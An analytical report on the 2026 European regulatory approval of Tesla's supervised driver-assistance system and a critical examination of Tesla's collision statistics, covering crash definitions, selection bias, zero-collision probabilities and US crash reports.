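RDW granted its provisional approval on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of assessment. The assessment included more than 1,000 test runs, which took more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and on public roads, including in busy city traffic. It also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe. Electrek reports that the wider programme included more than 4,500 test-track scenarios and 13,000 customer ride-alongs, and that Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements.

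This assessment is substantial and goes far beyond what a carmaker needs in the United States, where no authority approves driver assistance before sale. But its results are hard for outsiders to interpret. RDW compared recent Teslas without the system to test vehicles with it, and Tesla's European test data came from its own trained drivers, so a good result may reflect the drivers as well as the software. RDW says its experts checked Tesla's data collection and independently reviewed the statistics. Those checks should catch errors in the numbers, but they cannot correct for the difference between trained drivers and customers.

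Outside researchers objected to other figures. They called safety statistics that Tesla gave RDW misleading marketing, according to a Reuters report cited in NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). Two days later, in NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026), RDW denied that the data were misleading, and the Dutch infrastructure minister had taken the same position. Neither side can settle the dispute publicly while the approval file stays closed. Popa reports that Tesla asked for it to remain sealed.

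RDW's conclusion that Tesla's system is "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems" compares it with similar products, not with a careful person driving manually. In its April explanation, RDW said that using the system correctly makes a positive contribution to road safety. This claim covers only correct use and leaves open how many owners use the system that way. ETSC's *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* replies that independent research has found no safety benefit from this kind of assistance beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires.

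Driver monitoring is stricter in European cars than in American ones, and Tesla must show RDW any significant software update before releasing it. RDW also requires monthly rather than yearly reports for now. These should reveal a rise in crashes or warnings fairly quickly, but are less likely to reveal errors that neither the car nor the driver detected.

Oversight is less clear in the countries that adopted the Dutch approval. ETSC reports that a Swiss representative asked at a meeting on 1 July whether RDW would analyse reports for those countries. RDW answered that if a situation arose in one of them, it would contact the authorities there to discuss it. ETSC wants independent investigators to treat crashes with these systems more like aviation incidents, because a software fault in one car is present in every car that runs the same software.

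### Changes since April

Tesla has since accepted several changes. In *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, Afonso (2026) reports that RDW approved a lower cap on how far above the speed limit drivers can set the car. RDW also approved the new name, Tesla Assisted Driving.

According to ITHome's *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制*, a further update will make the car warn inattentive drivers earlier and record a full violation, or "strike", if the driver is inattentive during a manoeuvre. Drivers must also hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h. RDW approved additional protection against misuse but did not disclose the details. It tested the changes on a track and on public roads and found no adverse effects. Tesla decides when cars receive the update.

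Earlier warnings are the most relevant change for city driving, since cars should not reach 130 km/h there. The strike addresses the same danger as a ban on manoeuvres during inattention, but it penalises the driver after the car has begun to move over, so it may improve habits without making that lane change any safer. RDW could measure the effect by comparing how long drivers look away before and after the update.

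### The Flemish test

Flanders required a local test before recognising the Dutch approval. *Tesla completes Belgium's 5,000-km FSD Supervised local road tests* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a 5,000 km drive designed to cover situations that differ from those on Dutch roads, including trams, bicycle streets, supplementary signs, temporary signals at roadworks and the start of built-up areas.

A test of that length can find common faults but not rare ones. At the rate North American volunteers recorded with version 14, the whole test would produce only one or two critical disengagements. Even if the test produced no dangerous errors, the system could still make one every 1,700 km on average.

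The Flemish test drives were finished by 5 June, but the administration was still waiting for the complete file from RDW, which it wanted in order to prepare its advice. Mobility minister Annick De Ridder signed the approval on 10 June, according to newmobility.news' *Flanders allows Tesla's FSD Supervised on public roads*. Under Belgium's federal system, approval by one region applies to the whole country. In the Johanna.be test six weeks after the approval, the car's screen showed a wrong speed limit in all six cycle streets visited, although cycle streets had been on the list for the Flemish test.

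OECD's *Tesla FSD Approved in Flanders Despite Safety Warnings and Incident* reports that the minister approved the system despite internal warnings about safety risks and limited local testing, and mentions traffic violations and at least one incident. The entry is weak evidence of what officials knew, because it is an AI-generated summary of press coverage and gives no details of the warnings or the incident. Its account of traffic violations is consistent with Johanna.be's findings, though.

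Belgian owners must complete a tutorial and a two-question quiz before they first use the system. In the quiz, they must recognise when the system is on and confirm that they remain legally responsible. That may correct a basic misunderstanding, but it does not teach drivers where the car tends to make mistakes.

### Doubts in other countries

Nordic regulators were among the most sceptical. Newmobility.news reports that Swedish officials were "quite surprised" to learn that the system could exceed speed limits, and that Finnish officials questioned hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. Norway objected to the words "Self-Driving". EVMagz also lists Denmark among the countries with reservations.

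Some of these countries, including Denmark and Finland, have since accepted the Dutch approval. When Finland did so in November, its regulator said it expected further measures to keep drivers attentive before any EU-wide approval. Italy followed on 19 November but, according to SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026), requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel.

Sweden still opposes approval unless Tesla removes the ability to exceed speed limits, according to a Swedish Transport Administration letter described in TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. Germany's objections led to the new name and the 10% cap, and Germany now says it will support approval at EU level.

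ETSC objects to the procedure as well as the system. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it writes that the system appears to go beyond even the next planned revision of Regulation 171. It would prefer countries to develop the rules through the open United Nations process rather than through an exemption discussed in private. SicurAUTO.it notes one precedent for an Article 39 approval, Ford's BlueCruise, but that system works only on certain motorways.

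### The EU vote

As of early December 2026, the member states had not voted. Teslarati says a vote set for 6 October was postponed to December, but Tesla Mag reports that the October agenda listed only a discussion. *Le système de conduite assistée de Tesla en Europe devra attendre* (Grassi) reports that the next meeting was moved from 1 to 15 December. The agenda for that meeting is the first to mention a possible vote, with half an hour set aside for the item. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) also describes a vote that day as only possible.

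EU approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. According to Tesla Mag, the twelve countries that already allow the system have 28.6% of the population. Adding Germany and France would bring the total to 14 countries and 62.4%, so at least one more country would have to agree. If Germany agreed but France did not, supporters would still need countries with nearly half of the population of the other undecided states. Recognising the Dutch approval does not commit a country to vote for EU approval, as Finland's transport agency has said.

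Reports conflict on France's position. TechCentral.ie reported that France would not authorise the system as it stood and was concerned about speeding and driver attention. Tesla Mag found no public position, while Claims Journal reported that France would support authorisation at EU level. These accounts could all be accurate if France changed its view as Tesla changed the system.

On 2 December, Jakobi reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission considers further technical changes necessary before approval, and that all parties agree. The Netherlands had submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November. But SicurAUTO.it reports that ETSC knows of no Article 39 proposal that the committee has rejected, and that the Commission usually schedules a vote only when it expects a majority. Approval therefore looks more likely than rejection, though the Commission could still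 postpone the vote.

If the committee rejects the system, the Netherlands would have to withdraw its approval within six months, and the national approvals that depend on it would end too. If the committee approves the system, the Commission would have to seek changes to Regulation 171 to accommodate it. Other manufacturers could then build systems to the same conditions, including any rules in the final text on hands-on requests and manoeuvres that begin while the driver is looking away.

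## What the crash records show

Tesla's case for approval depends heavily on collision rates. But a Level 2 car's collision rate measures the car and its driver together, so it leaves out every error the driver corrected in time to avoid a crash.

On urban collectors in North America in 2025, Teslas using FSD (Supervised) had one recorded collision every 1.14 million km. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, had one every 555,000 km. Volunteers using version 13, the current version for most of that year, recorded a critical disengagement about every 550 to 800 km, depending on the release. At one every 800 km, drivers would have stepped in for safety about 1,400 times for each recorded collision.

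If one in 1,000 of those interventions prevented a collision, the car without its driver would have had about 2.1 collisions per million km, compared with 1.8 for manual drivers. If one in 10,000 did, the car alone would have had a lower rate than they did. Nobody has measured the true share, so we can't tell from a low collision rate whether the car alone would be safer than a manual driver.

### What Tesla counts as a collision

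Tesla counts a collision as major when an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. It counts a collision as minor when no such restraint deploys but the impact changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The total is the sum of the two categories and excludes lighter contact, such as a scraped door.

This threshold leaves out most crashes with people outside the car, because a light object barely slows a heavy one. If the two move together after the impact:

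**change in the car's speed = impact speed × struck mass ÷ (car's mass + struck mass)**

If a 1,900 kg car hits a stationary e-scooter at 50 km/h, and the rider and scooter together weigh 100 kg, the car slows by only 2.5 km/h. Unless the crash set off a restraint, it would count as neither major nor minor, even though it could kill the rider. A motorcycle and rider weighing 250 kg would still slow the car by less than 6 km/h.

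Tesla's collision rates therefore mainly reflect crashes with other vehicles and fixed objects. They are weak evidence about the safety of pedestrians, cyclists and scooter riders, who are most at risk in a dense city.

### Collision rates by type of road

Tesla's main comparison covers January to October 2025 in North America. All the cars using the system had Hardware 4, the newer cameras and computer. The table includes arterial roads, which carry through traffic and have few driveways or stops. It gives incidence rate ratios, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio of 0.60 means 40% fewer collisions per kilometre than in manual driving.

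| Road class | Major collisions, system on | Distance per major collision, system on | Distance per major collision, manual | Ratio, major | Ratio, minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 | 13.7 million km | 7.6 million km | 0.55 (0.46–0.66) | 0.48 |
| Arterial | 29 | 11.2 million km | 3.5 million km | 0.31 (0.22–0.45) | 0.41 |
| Urban collector | 162 | 4.2 million km | 2.1 million km | 0.50 (0.43–0.59) | 0.48 |
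| Local street | 49 | 2.7 million km | 1.6 million km | 0.60 (0.45–0.79) | 0.52 |

Major collisions were 69% less frequent on arterial roads, 50% on urban collectors and 40% on local streets, where both groups crashed most often. These differences are too large to be due to chance.

Across all roads combined, cars had 61% fewer major collisions with the system on, partly because drivers use it more on highways. If the assisted cars had driven the same mix of roads as the manual ones, while keeping their own collision rate on each type of road, the reduction would have been 48%.

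The system's rate of major collisions on urban collector roads also fell, from 0.67 per million miles in 2024 to 0.38 in 2025. The rate for manual driving barely changed, so safer roads probably don't explain the drop. Better software is a more likely explanation, but the distance driven with the system grew about 4.5-fold, and the new users may have driven in different conditions.

On local streets, cars using the system had 15 major collisions in 13 million miles in October 2025. That is a rate of 1.16 per million miles, compared with 1.03 in manual driving and 0.49 for the system over the previous nine months. Chance could explain part of the rise, since a search through many months and road classes will turn up some bad ones. The data stop in October, so they don't show whether the rise continued.

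### Comparison with European drivers

Tesla also compared the North American results with manually driven Teslas in Europe. The difference in major collisions disappeared on local streets, where the ratio was 0.96, with an interval from 0.72 to 1.29. On urban collectors the ratio was 0.84, just low enough to be statistically significant. Minor collisions were 24% less frequent on local streets and 13% less frequent on urban collectors.

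European manual drivers have about 40% fewer major collisions per kilometre than American ones on both kinds of street. The 0.96 therefore means that the American reduction of 40% is a poor forecast for a street in Rome or Amsterdam. It doesn't mean that the system would have no effect in Europe, because roads, speeds and driving habits differ there and the assisted cars in this comparison never drove on European roads.

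### Choosing when to use the system

Tesla's comparisons across the fleet do not control for weather, lighting, time of day, traffic density or the complexity of the situation. Tesla describes the results as "observational associations" rather than causal estimates. This concession is important because drivers decide when to switch the system on.

In an invented example, manual drivers have one collision per 10 million km in easy conditions and ten in difficult ones, such as a crowded junction in heavy rain. The system has the same collision rates. But owners mostly switch it off when conditions get difficult, so difficult conditions make up 2% of the assisted distance and 12% of the manual distance. Overall, the system then has 1.18 collisions per 10 million km and manual drivers have 2.08, so the system appears 43% safer even though it has prevented no crashes.

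The bias could also make the system look less safe than it is, if owners use it when they are tired or in dense traffic. The size of the bias is unknown, but it could be as large as the whole reduction on local streets without extreme behaviour by owners.

The cars and owners may differ too. Tesla limits the assisted group to Hardware 4 cars but describes no such limit for the manual group, which would therefore include older cars. A study of lane changes used a better comparison group, limited to Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled the system. Off the highway, there were 34 minor collisions in 214 million assisted lane changes and 1,158 in 394 million manual ones.

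That is a 95% reduction, compared with about 50% for minor collisions in general. A car that monitors every side at once may well be better at changing lanes, but it can also wait for an easy gap, while manual drivers sometimes have to force their way over. Tesla also does not explain how it counts a lane change that the driver cancels or completes by hand. The study had no major collisions during assisted lane changes.

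### Takeovers just before impact

Tesla attributes a collision to its driver assistance system if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. A driver who sees a crash coming will usually brake, which switches the system off. If Tesla counted only collisions with the system still on, many of the system's worst failures would be recorded as crashes under manual driving.

At 50 km/h, a car travels 69 metres in five seconds, so this rule should catch nearly all last-moment takeovers and cases where the system switches itself off. It can also inflate the system's crash total, because a crash still counts if the driver takes over while the system is working well and hits something three seconds later.

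The rule misses problems that take longer to develop. If the car chooses the wrong lane, the driver may take over and hit another vehicle eight seconds later while trying to return to the right one. Tesla would record that as a manual collision. Such cases are probably much rarer than last-moment takeovers, so drivers' choices about when to use the system are the more serious source of bias.

### Near-collisions

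Collisions are rare, so Tesla also counts activations of automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when the car detects an imminent crash. The table shows the average distance between activations on the two types of city street. Owners drove the assisted cars in North America, while Tesla's trained drivers drove them in Europe.

| Region and road | Manual, by owners | System on |
|---|---|---|
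| North America, urban collectors | 7,000 km | 36,500 km |
| North America, local streets | 4,700 km | 28,800 km |
| Europe, urban collectors | 3,500 km | 13,500 km |
| Europe, local streets | 2,460 km | 2,360 km |

On European local streets, the system had no advantage over manual driving. Tesla points out that this result comes from only 37 activations in 54,000 miles and mixes two software versions. Tesla also says that rates on every other class of European road were 77% to 97% lower than in manual driving, but by its own figures the reduction on urban collectors was 74%.

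On local streets, assisted cars braked in an emergency about 12 times as often in Europe as in North America. For manually driven cars, the ratio was less than two, so different roads explain only part of the difference between the regions. Tesla argues that its European results show the system's "true performance" because drivers there intervene as little as possible. By that reasoning, some of the North American advantage comes from owners who brake before the emergency system has to. Harder test routes and less training on European streets could also contribute.

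Emergency braking has another weakness as a measure of safety. It relies on the same cameras as the driving software, so if both fail to detect a trailer, the brakes don't activate and the drive could look uneventful.

Tesla's other measures are less directly related to crashes. Clubic's *Tesla met la pression sur les régulateurs européens* reports that seven road-safety researchers consulted by Reuters thought that horn and indicator use were poor signals of danger and that the link between hard braking and crashes was poorly established. Tesla cites research linking hard braking to risk. Even if that link holds for human drivers, software that brakes smoothly may choose the wrong lane or miss a sign.

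### Zero collisions in Europe

Tesla's trained drivers covered 993,940 miles (1.6 million km) in Europe with the system on and had no major or minor collisions. How surprising that is depends on the expected number of collisions, which we can calculate by multiplying the distance on each class of road by the collision rate of European owners driving manually.

| Road class | Distance, system on | Manual collisions per million miles | Expected collisions |
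|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.55 million miles | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Arterial | 0.15 million miles | 1.07 | 0.16 |
| Urban collector | 0.24 million miles | 1.64 | 0.39 |
| Local street | 0.06 million miles | 2.52 | 0.15 |
| All roads | 0.99 million miles | | 1.04 |

If collisions happen independently at this average rate, the chance of having none is:

**e^(−1.04) ≈ 0.35**

A fleet that crashed as often as ordinary European owners would have no collisions over the same distance about 35% of the time, and no major collisions 78% of the time. The fleet's collision-free record is also compatible with a true collision rate nearly three times the owners'. A fleet would need to drive about 2.9 million miles without a collision to provide good evidence that it crashes less often than the owners do.

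In the same programme, Tesla's trained operators also drove 1.95 million miles manually to collect training data, and they had no collisions either. At the owners' rates, they would have been expected to have about 2.3. So skilled, careful drivers can avoid collisions without the system, over twice the distance driven with it.

### Dutch and Belgian collisions

The first European data from ordinary owners came after the Netherlands approved Tesla FSD. Tesla Oracle's *Belgium approves Tesla FSD* reports Tesla's claim of 3.5 times fewer collisions between 10 April and 5 June 2026. According to Autoblog.nl's *Worden de Nederlandse wegen veiliger van zelfrijdende Tesla's?*, the comparison was with manually driven Teslas that had active safety features.

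The underlying counts in AutoWeek's *Zelfrijdende Tesla's in Nederland 3,5 keer minder vaak* show a much smaller difference off the motorway. The table also includes similar figures for Belgium, covering mid-June to the end of August, from Matta's *150 vs. 1*.

| Country and road | System on | Manual | Expected with the system on, at the manual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, motorways | 0 in 16.6 million km | 33 in 158.7 million km | 3.5 |
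| Netherlands, other roads | 3 in 7.0 million km | 109 in 152.9 million km | 5.0 |
| Belgium, other roads | 1 in 9.5 million km | 150 in 146.9 million km | 9.7 |

Off the motorway, Dutch drivers using assistance had three collisions, where five would be expected at the manual rate. That is lower by a factor of 1.7, but if assistance gave no advantage, three or fewer collisions would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The headline figure is higher partly because owners did 70% of their assisted driving on motorways, compared with 51% of their manual driving.

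Tesla also claimed 3.4 times fewer collisions on motorways, and AutoWeek notes that the company did not explain the calculation. The ratio cannot be calculated by dividing by zero collisions. Tesla may have treated the zero as one, which would give about 3.4 or 3.5.

The Belgian result is statistically much stronger. If the system made no difference, one collision or none would occur less than once in 1,000 such periods. Together, the two countries had four collisions off the motorway, compared with about 15 expected at the rates for manual driving. This is reasonable evidence that assisted driving in the first months involved fewer recorded collisions, though not that the system caused the whole difference. Matta calls the Belgian data official but does not say who produced them.

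New owners may also have been unusually careful at first and may have used the system mostly on familiar or easy roads. The "Other roads" category includes country roads and small towns as well as city centres, so neither country's figures isolate dense traffic.

RDW wrote in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with the system "without any relevant incidents". Tesla's count for almost the same distance includes three collisions. Both can be true if RDW counts only incidents that the system caused, but RDW does not define "relevant".

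*Tesla legt neue Sicherheitsdaten zu FSD in Europa vor* (Hesse, 2026) reports that by September Tesla was claiming collisions were 4.1 times less likely with the system in five European countries, where more than 70,000 drivers together covered over a million km a day. If the 4.1 figure combines motorways and streets, as the Dutch one does, it overstates the difference on city streets.

### Claims against the average vehicle

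Tesla's most dramatic claims compare its cars with the average American vehicle. Citing a Reuters investigation, Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* that these claims reached regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands. According to Interia's *Tesla FSD pod ostrzałem. Reuters kwestionuje dane o bezpieczeństwie*, they included claims that cars using FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes and that wide adoption could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries.

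Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted criticised Tesla's crash figures, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*. They mainly objected that Tesla compared different kinds of crash. Clubic explains that Tesla counted only airbag crashes for its own cars but compared them with all federally recorded crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Many cars need towing after crashes that don't set off an airbag, so this comparison makes the average vehicle look worse.

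The comparison also set new Teslas against a much older fleet. In Tesla's own data for urban collector roads, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had about half as many major collisions per mile as early models without them. Much of any advantage over the average vehicle would therefore remain even if the driver never switched the system on.

AutoWeek's *Tesla heeft misleidende informatie aan RDW gegeven* reports that the estimate of lives saved also assumes every American vehicle, including motorcycles and lorries, is replaced by a Tesla that is at least seven times safer. RDW says it did not base its approval on Tesla's marketing material, so the criticism weakens Tesla's public claims more than it weakens the approval.

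Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports that Tesla updated its North American figures in October 2026 to 1,579 major collisions in 9.48 billion miles over 12 months. Tesla claimed nine times fewer major collisions than the estimated American average and three times fewer than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Adjusting for the mix of roads would probably reduce the threefold advantage, since the same adjustment to the 2025 data cut a 2.5-fold advantage to less than twofold.

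Figures from Australia and New Zealand are also not split by type of road. techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer* reports one collision every 1.78 million km with the system and one every 1.07 million km in manual driving, a 40% reduction over 160 million km. If owners there favour highways as much as North Americans do, the reduction on a matched mix of roads would be about 25%.

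### US crash reports and recent deaths

Tesla's collision rates come from the company itself, but outsiders can also use American crash reports. Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required manufacturers to report certain serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact. These include crashes in which someone dies, goes to hospital or is struck while walking or cycling. The reports can therefore include a crash with a scooter rider even if it falls below Tesla's 8 km/h threshold.

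The crash records cannot provide a crash rate because they do not include how far cars drove with the system on, and a manufacturer can report only the crashes it learns about. The reporting order also covers crashes that the system did not cause, so the records may list a Tesla that another driver hit from behind alongside one that ran a red light.

Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold details as confidential business information, and Tesla does so extensively. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars had stopped. They might have stopped for an obstacle that did not exist, which would be a driving error by the system, or because the driver had ignored repeated attention warnings, which would show that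 the system's response to an inattentive driver can be dangerous. Without the redacted text, nobody outside Tesla and the authorities can tell which explanation is right.

In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths found in NHTSA's records. Autopilot is Tesla's simpler system, intended mainly for highways, so a crash that may have involved either Autopilot or FSD is poor evidence about city driving. Fatal crashes justify investigation, but five cases with no information about distance driven or cause do not show whether the system raises or lowers the risk of death.

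Investigations such as NHTSA's inquiry into traffic violations can fill some of these gaps, because the agency can demand data that the public never sees. Publishing the software version, road type and a plain account of what happened would let outsiders study city crashes without waiting years for a formal finding.

### Robotaxis with safety monitors

A safety monitor in the passenger seat of a Tesla robotaxi in Austin can stop the car but cannot easily steer it, so the monitor supervises it differently from an owner at the wheel. Combining the robotaxis' crashes with those of privately owned cars would also mix different software and very different roads.

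Companies must report minor crashes for driverless systems that they would not have to report for Level 2 systems, so NHTSA's records can include a robotaxi scraping a parked car but not a private Tesla doing the same. Comparing robotaxi crashes per mile from these records with Tesla's major collision rate would therefore make robotaxis look far worse than they are.

The fleet is also small. At the collision rate for manual driving on North American urban collector roads, cars would have about two major or minor collisions in a million km of city driving. The actual count could easily be zero or four by chance. So few crashes cannot show whether cars with monitors are safer than human drivers, though they can reveal a fault worth correcting.

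### Insurance claims and missing data on riders

Insurers have a financial reason to measure crash risk accurately, and their claims include low-speed damage and injuries to people outside the car. techAU reports that Zurich Australia now offers lower premiums to Tesla owners who use FSD (Supervised). techAU argues that this effectively confirms Tesla's safety data.

The discount is weak evidence that the system helps. It applies through InsureMyTesla, a programme tied to the brand, and an insurer may cut prices to attract customers or because people who use the system are already careful drivers. Others could judge how much the system helps only if Zurich published claim rates for the same drivers with it on and off, separated by type of road.

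No published insurer or academic study appears to give a crash rate for FSD (Supervised) in dense city traffic, or a rate for its crashes with cyclists and scooter riders. The most useful study would link police and hospital records to the cars' own data, because hospitals record injured riders even when the impact barely slows the car. It would also need the distance driven with and without the system on the same streets, in similar weather and at similar times of day.
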